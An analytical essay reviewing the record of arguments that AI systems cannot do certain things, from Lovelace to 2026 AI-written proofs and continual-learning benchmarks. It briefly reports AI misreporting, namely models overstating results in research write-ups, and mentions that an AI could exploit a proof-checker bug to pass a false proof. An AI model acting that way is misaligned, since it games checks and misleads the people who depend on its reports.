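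In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether good predictions require an accurate model of the world by training transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that couldn't physically exist. The faulty map made detours harder. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, the share of journeys that one model completed fell from nearly 100 percent to about 67 percent.

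In 2025 they trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A program that searches for formulas fitted a nonsensical law to the model's predictions, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Leading LLMs of 2025, whose training data certainly included Newton's law, also failed to apply it when the researchers put examples of forces in the prompt and asked for more.

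This is good evidence that the small transformer hadn't learned the law of gravity, but its training task hardly required it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, and astronomers used his laws to predict the planets' positions for decades before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. A model trained only to continue orbits can succeed in the same way. The result for LLMs is more worrying, because they had the law available and didn't recognise that it applied.

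### What the training objective leaves open

Next-token training favours whatever method predicts the training text best, and different methods can predict it equally well. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to do clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). All of them learned it, but they used at least two different algorithms, and a small change to a network's design could change which one it learned. The training data matter too. In Vafa and colleagues' taxi study, models trained on random routes handled closed streets much better than models trained on the shortest routes, probably because the random routes covered more of the map.

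The objective determines which mistakes training penalizes most. It puts strong pressure on a network to get common text right, weak pressure to get rare text right, and none to recall a fact in an order that never comes up. The predictions about ciphers, reversed facts and rare birthdays held because they relied only on these pressures. A claim that a model has no plan, or no representation of the board, is about the method the model learned, which the objective doesn't determine. A model's accurate predictions don't show that it has learned a general law either, as the simulated planets demonstrate. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to look inside it or test it where a rule of thumb and the general law give different answers, as Vafa and colleagues did by closing streets.

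## Models that only recombine what they have read: new mathematics and research, 2023–2026

Many critics have argued that even an LLM that has learned general methods might only be able to solve problems much like those people have already solved. The mechanism premise is that the model learns from text that records what people already know. The bridging premise is that such a learner can fill gaps between known ideas but can't discover anything beyond them, much as Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could not originate anything.

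In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that LLMs are good at imitation but poor at innovation. In one test, children and models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is most like a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children usually chose the teapot, and the models did worse. The paper's title qualifies what models cannot do with "(yet)", so the paper made no claim about later models.

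In a related question that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not connected any of it to make a discovery. By this standard, one discovery made from known facts would be a counterexample.

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, wrote that LLMs were mostly "filling in the interpolation gaps between what humans already know". He expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said this would not be the kind of breakthrough he meant. In mathematics, he would count finding connections between unrelated fields that open up a new area of research. Fortune (2025) reported in June that he took a similar view of games and thought inventing Go was a bigger challenge than mastering it.

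### What recombining can produce

To interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones, such as the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two. The word suggests a modest step, but this is misleading for data with many dimensions. Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each described by 1,000 independent numbers. On any one of those numbers, a new example falls within the range of the old ones with probability 99/101, or about 98 percent. The probability that it does so on all 1,000 is

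(99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

In high-dimensional data, almost every new example lies outside the old ones in some respect. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that learning from such data therefore always involves extrapolation.

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, cites the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". By this definition, every proof recombines known material, including the proofs that made mathematicians famous. The difficulty is finding the right combination among an enormous number of possible ones. People who argue that AI can't produce new mathematics because it only recombines what it has read would need to explain why a system trained on text can't search those combinations well, and they have rarely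 tried to.

### From contest problems to open ones

The Olympiad results of July 2025 were a first test. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The problems were new to the models, but the people who set them knew the answers, so Wolf could fairly call them exam questions.

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine credits an internal OpenAI model with the "clever solution".

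A larger result followed on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion break down. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to TVP World, the proof concerns a fluid subject to a smooth external force.

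OpenAI said the model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents needed 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

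The agents may have had some indirect help. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of a solution, and it helps to know that a problem can be solved. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents never saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. A defender of the recombination claim could suspect that the model had picked up unpublished ideas this way. OpenAI replies that the two proofs differ significantly. Even if the suspicion were right, much of the earlier work also came from AI models.

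People contributed much less to OpenAI's next release. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 open problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

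The quality was uneven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Huiberts (2026) complained in *This is normal bad work* of further serious errors and wrote that OpenAI didn't bother to attribute ideas properly. Poor attribution makes it hard to tell which steps are new and which the model took from earlier papers. But a result that nobody had proved before is new even if every step has a precedent.

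### How Lean checks a proof

About 45 percent of the October papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to a November post on the Xena Project blog. This is a very small example:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) :
    2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n) := by ring
```

The part before ":=" is the statement that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) for any whole numbers m and n. The part after it is the proof, here an instruction to use the ordinary rules of algebra. Lean expands the instruction into individual logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If the statement ended in 2 * (m + n + 1), it would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

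A person therefore has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Bender and colleagues, writing about stochastic parrots, suspected that the reader supplies the coherence in a model's text. The check also answers that suspicion, because the kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The check covers only the Lean code, not an English version of the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

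x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. At one point the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, which is enough to settle whether an AI system proved it.

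### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. He warns that bugs in Lean's kernel have previously allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a determined AI could exploit such a bug. He still expects the proof to stand, because OpenAI and others have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them.

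The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
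- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The last check addresses Aaronson's worry, because different people writing programs in different languages are very unlikely to introduce the same bug.

Alpöge guided this work far more than OpenAI's staff guided the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report of months of repeated work with an expert in charge. By Alpöge's account, reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as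 saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Aaronson reported in a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

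determinant = ad − bc  
permanent = ad + bc

For a 20 × 20 grid, both formulas have 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but a shortcut computes the determinant in several thousand operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Nobody had these proofs before, so the models can't have retrieved them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still be called a recombination of known mathematics. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early analysis, the proof seems to use the full power of the Langlands program, a web of results and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. But if recombining known mathematics can prove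 the Riemann hypothesis, then a model that can only recombine is barred from little that mathematicians wanted proved. Someone who holds that models only recombine could credit Alpöge with the original ideas, but that doesn't work for the October results, where the model usually had just one prompt.

The claim that a model trained on existing text cannot discover new mathematics is *refuted*. Wolf's statement that LLMs hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts was about the models of early 2025, so it was at most *true of the named system only*.

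Wolf's forecast about larger breakthroughs is *standing*. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famous move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. Wolf deserves credit for dismissing Move 37, before the proofs appeared, as a straight-A student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go. He could say the same of a proof that answers Riemann's question. The 17.4 million lines may contain the sort of connection between fields he asked for, but no one can tell until mathematicians work out the ideas in them.

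### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede deny that AI has really solved these problems. In their earlier essay on Navier–Stokes (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. People used to need such ideas to find a complicated logical proof, so the two usually came together. AI can now supply a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they regard that as an answer but not a solution.

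Mathematicians want more than certainty from a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no paper explaining the AI proof. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

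The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, saying that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. That is also true of long human proofs, and the four checks leave very little reason to doubt this one. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

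The objection about intelligibility is also a different claim. The recombination claim was that a model could not find such proofs, whereas De Toffoli and Duede complain that people do not understand the proofs it found. AI can find a correct proof that nobody understands, and at the end of November 2026 this was the case. The triumph is also less empty than their title suggests, because mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold without that condition, whether or not anyone understands why.

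Their argument does suggest a new capability claim, that AI can't write proofs people can follow. There is already some evidence against it. On 20 November, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and the Riemann proof came last. The first was a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They wrote it with heavy AI assistance, so it doesn't show what a model could do alone. De Toffoli and Duede say that even an intelligible proof by AI would not settle the matter, because mathematicians also develop concepts, choose questions and teach. A model might be able to do some of these things, and the best way to find out is to test them.

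### Research without a proof checker

Wolf himself proposed such a test, which would take a recent discovery that a model could not have seen and check whether the model would ask the right questions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a similar test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

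Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

These small tests are weak evidence of a permanent limit. They covered one training method and two research questions, and they did not use the unreleased models that produced the largest mathematical results. But they fit a wider pattern that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

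How hard the work is to check explains this gap better than the recombination claim does. The models learned from existing text in both cases, so that claim doesn't explain the difference. If only 1 in 1,000 of a model's attempts at a theorem is a correct proof, Lean can pick it out. Without a checker, somebody would have to read about 999 wrong proofs for every right one. A checker also helps in training, since reinforcement learning can reward each proof that passes. The quality of a research question is much harder to score, and people may disagree about it for years.

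Checking can't be the whole explanation, because the models did badly even though Epoch AI could measure how much each training method improved a model. Each measurement required an experiment, so the models could try far fewer ideas than a model that searches for proofs. They may also have been worse at choosing which ideas to try.

Two claims are *standing*: that LLMs cannot open up a new field of research, and that they cannot match people at inventing research methods they haven't read about. Neither claim follows from the fact that LLMs learn from text. Wolf's forecast was conditional on training. He wrote that models would not produce scientific revolutions "until we find a way to incentivize them to question their knowledge". If developers find a way to reward good questions as reliably as they can reward correct proofs using Lean, his argument gives no reason to expect the limit to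 remain.

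## What the record means for judging future systems

The table lists the main arguments so far by date. Where an author made several claims, it gives the main one about capability. The last column gives the premise that turned out to be false.

| Argument | Date | What it said a machine could not do | Verdict | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace on the Analytical Engine | 1843 | Originate anything | *True of the named system only* | Mechanism, for later machines: people supply the method |
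| Chomsky on statistical models | 1957 | Tell grammatical from ungrammatical strings that have never occurred | *Refuted* | Bridging: frequencies can't separate two unseen strings |
| Bar-Hillel on translation | 1960 | Approach the quality of a qualified translator | *Refuted* | Bridging: people would have to enter the knowledge |
| Lucas on Gödel's theorem | 1961 | Prove its own Gödel sentence, if consistent | *Standing* | None |
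| Dreyfus on digital computers | 1965 | Cope with natural language, or play chess and go well | *Refuted* | Bridging: a machine that handles explicit numbers can handle only explicit facts |
| Minsky and Papert on perceptrons | 1969 | Gain much from having many layers | *Refuted* | Bridging: the limits of one layer carry over to many |
| Searle's room and Block's table | 1980–81 | Nothing that a test could show | *Not about behaviour* | None that performance can test |
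| Fodor and Pylyshyn on networks | 1988 | Recombine familiar words in new ways | *Refuted* | Bridging: learning from examples can't do the work of symbols |
| The octopus | 2020 | Add three and five after training only on text | *Refuted* | Bridging: text alone can't teach a learner to add |
| Marcus and Davis's prompts | 2020 | Reason about everyday situations | *True of the named system only* | Bridging: learning how people use words teaches nothing about the world |
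| The stochastic parrot | 2021 | Mean anything by its words | *Not about behaviour* | None that performance can test |
| LeCun on the moving table | 2022 | Learn from text that objects move with the table they are on | *Refuted* | Bridging: no text contains the information |
| LeCun on compounding errors | 2022–23 | Get long answers right | *Refuted* | Bridging: a model can't undo its errors |
| Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers | 2022 | Do some long serial computations in one pass | *Standing* | None |
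| Pattern matching | 2022–25 | Plan, or solve new kinds of puzzle | *Refuted* | Bridging: familiar steps can't combine into a new plan |
| Recombination | 2023–25 | Discover new mathematics | *Refuted* | Bridging: combining known ideas yields nothing new |
| Sikka and Sikka on operations | 2025 | Complete tasks that need more operations than the model spends on the prompt | *Refuted* for agents | Mechanism: the model computes only on the prompt |
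| Wolf on breakthroughs | 2025 | Open up a new field of research | *Standing* | None so far |

The critics usually described the machine correctly. Their mechanism premise failed in only two rows, while their bridging premise failed in eleven.

### Where the arguments went wrong

Some critics gave no real reason to believe the bridging premise. They committed the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a system can't do something from a low-level description of it alone. Millière and Buckner compare this to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

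How a system works can rule some things out. A piano can't hold a note at full volume, because the sound of a struck string dies away. That argument works because a property of struck strings conflicts with the task. Saying that a language model "only predicts the next token" doesn't show that it can't plan or do arithmetic, because predicting the next token doesn't conflict with either.

Millière and Buckner also suggest that deflationary explanations are better used as null hypotheses. A researcher starts by supposing that a model merely retrieves stored answers, like Block's machine, and then looks for results that retrieval can't explain. Psychologists have long studied animals this way. This supposition is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples, even when the answers are random. But many critics have presented the supposition as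 a finding, when it is a starting point for tests.

Another mistake is to confuse the goal of training with the method the trained system uses. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. He adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A pupil may learn addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word, but still solves sums by adding.

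The comparison with the brain is only as sound as the theory of predictive coding, but Alexander's main point doesn't depend on that theory. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce something that works quite differently from the process itself. This doesn't show that an LLM has learned good methods. The training goal also still affects how models perform, since they make more errors when the right answer is an improbable sentence.

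People make a similar mistake when they assume that a model can't be smarter than the people who wrote its training text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a hypothetical example in which doctors record cases of a new disease they don't understand. Anyone can write "spikes a fever" after seeing it happen, but to predict it reliably from the earlier notes, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. Some experiments support this. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Carlini (2025) mentions research in which language models trained on chess games between weak players played better than any of those players.

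Several critics found a real limit on one component and applied it to the whole system. Minsky and Papert's theorems were about one trained layer, and Merrill and Sabharwal's was about one pass through a transformer. Sikka and Sikka counted the operations a model performs on the prompt, and LeCun considered a model that never checks its work. A whole system may be able to do what one component can't, just as most people can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

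Others noticed that AI systems lacked something and assumed that nobody could supply it. Bar-Hillel assumed this about knowledge of the world, and Dreyfus about the ability to pick out what matters in a situation, but training later gave systems much of both.

### Why claims about minds need different evidence

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments of this form, but their subject is whether LLMs have minds. They discuss two strategies that sceptics use.

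The robustness strategy starts from failures. For example, a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, so the tutor concludes that the student never understood arithmetic. Sceptics reason the same way when an LLM fails a reworded question.

Sceptics who use the etiological strategy argue that how a model came about or how it works explains its behaviour without any need for a mind. This succeeds only if their explanation competes with one that appeals to a mind, and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. Firing neurons explain what people do, yet most of us don't conclude that people have no beliefs. A sceptic has to either draw that conclusion or explain why LLMs are different.

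Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a failure doesn't always show that an ability is missing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. This is a good reason not to conclude from one mistake that people, or LLMs, can't understand the question. But a user who needed the right answer still didn't get it, so the failure counts fully against a claim about what the system can do.

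The etiological strategy, which appeals to how a model came to produce its output, works better against a model's claims to have feelings than against its mathematical proofs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that LLMs learn from many human descriptions of feelings, and that this plausibly explains why a model says it has feelings. Its statements are therefore poor evidence of consciousness. But a proof that passes every check is correct however the model came to write it.

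They conclude that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to LLMs in a modest sense, but that attributing consciousness requires much more caution. Someone could accept or reject all of this without changing any forecast about which tasks LLMs will be able to do.

### Why the table makes critics look worse than they were

Eleven refutations in 18 rows may overstate how likely the next argument of this kind is to fail, because the table contains famous arguments, and a dramatic failure is one of the things that makes an argument famous. People still tell the story of Dreyfus losing to Mac Hack, for example. Nobody has a list of all the arguments that critics have made, including correct ones that were forgotten because their subjects were dull.

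The record of settled claims is also biased against the critics. One success refutes an undated claim that machines cannot do something, but repeated failures cannot confirm it without a proof. Suppose critics made 100 such claims in 1960 and half were true. If machines have since refuted 40 of the false ones, the record is 40 refuted and none confirmed, although the critics were right half the time.

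The verdicts also leave out timing. A government deciding in 1960 whether to fund a translation system due by 1970 would have done well to listen to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's doubts about chess held for 32 years and his doubts about go for 51. Critics have often been right about the machines of their time and of the following decade, and many decisions depend only on those machines.

Arguments that AI cannot do something seem to be failing faster than they used to. Chollet's view that LLMs could not solve his puzzles lasted about five years, and LeCun's claim about the moving table lasted about one. Part of this speedup is probably real, but part of it appears only because slower failures haven't happened yet. An argument from 2020 that takes forty years to fail won't be refuted until 2060, so any recent argument that has already been refuted was refuted quickly.

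Vague wording makes the track record harder to judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much from them, because many were too imprecise to grade, and the information needed to check the precise ones was sometimes hard to find.

### The optimists' record

Predictions that machines would soon do something have a poor record too. Simon's 1957 forecasts were typical of their time. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky as saying in the 1970s that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and "grease a car".

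In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues studied such forecasts more systematically, using 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Experts disagreed about as much as other people did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern, so people seem to have kept moving the date as time passed.

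The study also suggests that credentials are a poor guide to who will be right. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, had built or programmed some of the first computers. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth forecasts should, by all reasonable measures, have been far more reliable than his, but that the opposite was true. They think this is partly because experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which AI forecasters seldom get.

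They also distinguished progress that needs steady work from progress that needs new ideas, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder to date. They wrote that nobody could say when someone would prove the hypothesis, and that if human-level AI was similarly hard to build, forecasts of its arrival would be just as unreliable. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, twelve years after the study, but we can't infer from their proof how many new ideas human-level AI still needs.

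How a claim is worded also affects the optimists' record. A forecast that names a year fails if the predicted result hasn't happened by then. An optimist who says only that machines will do something "eventually" can't be refuted, just as a critic who says they "cannot" do it can't be confirmed.

Forecasts on fixed questions are better evidence, because the organisers choose the question and the date before anyone knows the answer, and a forecaster can err in either direction. In 2022, 169 people made such forecasts in a tournament, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, LLMs did much better than participants expected on three well-known tests, including one of competition mathematics. Superforecasters,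 who have a record of accurate forecasts, underestimated AI progress the most.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found the same for benchmarks on a public forecasting site, but it also found that forecasters overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications. These results are a reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than one otherwise would. However, most of the surprises came from the rapid improvement of LLMs, so they don't count as many independent cases. A high benchmark score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job.

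### A failed "cannot" is not a "soon"

Refuting an argument that machines cannot do something removes one reason for doubt, but it gives no reason to expect success by any particular date. There was already a good case against Bar-Hillel's argument in 1960, since he had mentioned learning machines himself, but good automatic translation took more than another half a century.

Until around 2021, Carlini was fairly sure that next-token prediction would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and he is unusually frank about having been wrong. He now compares arguments about what LLMs cannot do with the claim that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers. Physics explains why towers won't work, but he knows of no law that limits LLMs.

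But he doesn't conclude that progress will continue. NASA began work in 1958 and landed people on the moon in 1969. Someone extending that trend would have expected a permanent base there within a few years. No one has been able to show that a base is impossible, but none has been built. NASA's share of federal spending grew about fortyfold in seven years, then fell by half within five. Progress in AI has also relied on rapidly rising spending, and could slow if investors lose patience, even if no task is beyond the method.

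The success of people who bet on AI early also counts for less than it seems. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews admits that he once thought several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. They were right, but people who devoted their careers to technologies that came to nothing rarely become the subject of such essays.

### How much one argument should change an estimate

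Suppose there are 100 tasks that AI can't do yet, and it will be able to do 40 of them within five years. If you know nothing else about one of these tasks, the chance that AI will be able to do it by then is 40 percent. The table shows how four kinds of evidence would change that estimate. All the numbers are made up.

| Evidence about the task | Of the 40 soon achieved, how many have it | Of the 60 others, how many have it | Chance of success given the evidence |
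|---|---|---|---|
| Someone argues that the mechanism rules it out | 12 | 20 | 12/32 = 38% |
| A proof seems to rule it out for the system in use | 1 | 12 | 1/13 = 8% |
| Measured scores have been flat for years | 4 | 30 | 4/34 = 12% |
| Measured scores are rising steadily towards success | 24 | 9 | 24/33 = 73% |

In the first row, critics make the argument about 30 percent of the tasks that AI soon achieves and 33 percent of those that it doesn't. Hearing the argument therefore lowers the chance only from 40 to 38 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

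odds after = odds before × (share of achieved tasks with the evidence ÷ share of other tasks with the evidence)

For the argument, this is (40/60) × (0.30/0.333) = 0.6, or 12 to 20.

The real shares could be different, and they can't be calculated from the historical record, which includes only tasks that somebody argued about. One reason to expect the two shares to be close is that few people argue that AI can't do what it already does, or what nobody is trying to make it do. They argue about tasks near the edge of what machines can do, which are the tasks machines are most likely to master next. A critic with a good record of picking the right tasks would deserve more weight.

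A proof changes the estimate much more, because people rarely have one for a task that AI is about to achieve. The chance in the second row is still not zero, since the proof may not apply to the system it seems to cover. For example, the theorem about one pass through a transformer is correct, but it would have been wrong to use it to rule out long computations by a model with a chain of thought.

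Measurements can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose you hear a critic's argument about a task on which scores are rising steadily. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, you multiply both ratios:

(40/60) × 0.9 × 4 = 2.4

This gives a chance of 71 percent, compared with 73 percent without the argument. The critic's argument and the poor scores often aren't independent, because critics choose tasks on which current models do badly. In that case, counting the argument as well as the scores would count the same evidence twice.

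### Four questions for a new argument

The mistakes in the record suggest some questions to ask about any new argument that AI cannot do something:

1. Is the mechanism premise true of the system as people use it, including its written steps, tools and notes?
2. Has anyone proved the bridging premise, or does it rest on the fact that nobody yet knows a way?
3. Would the same reasoning rule out brains, or something that machines already do?
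4. What result, by what date, would show that the argument is wrong?

Asking about the system as people use it would have exposed the problem with counting only the operations on the prompt. Bar-Hillel's argument fails the second question. The supposed proof that nobody can learn human-like behaviour from data fails the third, since it would also rule out recognising photographs. The octopus argument fails the fourth, because "a sufficiently sensitive test" could always mean the next test. Carlini similarly advises anyone who believes that LLMs have a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific line and admit the mistake if a model crosses it.

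### An example: learning after deployment

One of the most widely discussed current arguments is that LLMs stop learning once developers release them. Their weights stay fixed, so a model doesn't improve with practice as a new employee does. Patel (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use LLMs to help with his podcast, for example by choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten.

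Dwarkesh Patel compares using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No pupil will learn to play from the notes, however good they become. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the premise he uses to connect this limitation to AGI, that either models will soon learn on the job or "AGI is not imminent".

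**Is the premise true of the system in use?** The weights are fixed, but an agent can keep its notes, files and past conversations. Patel grants that LLMs improve within a session. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. If it learns how the database works, it can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

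Across six kinds of task, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given its full history, gained 25.4 percent of what it could have gained from experience. Systems with special memory software generally did worse than those that just kept the history. Systems often stuck to an early mistake despite feedback.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their history led fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead shrank to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner but didn't consistently lead to better ones. Most comparisons ran only once, so the small differences at the end mean little.

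These results contradict the claim in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that LLMs have made "no progress" on continual learning, but they support Patel's more careful claim that LLMs don't yet learn as people do.

No one has proved the bridging premise, and fixed weights don't rule out learning in principle. A transformer with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation, including any procedure for learning. In practice, learning this way is difficult because software replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. Patel reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has then undone improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

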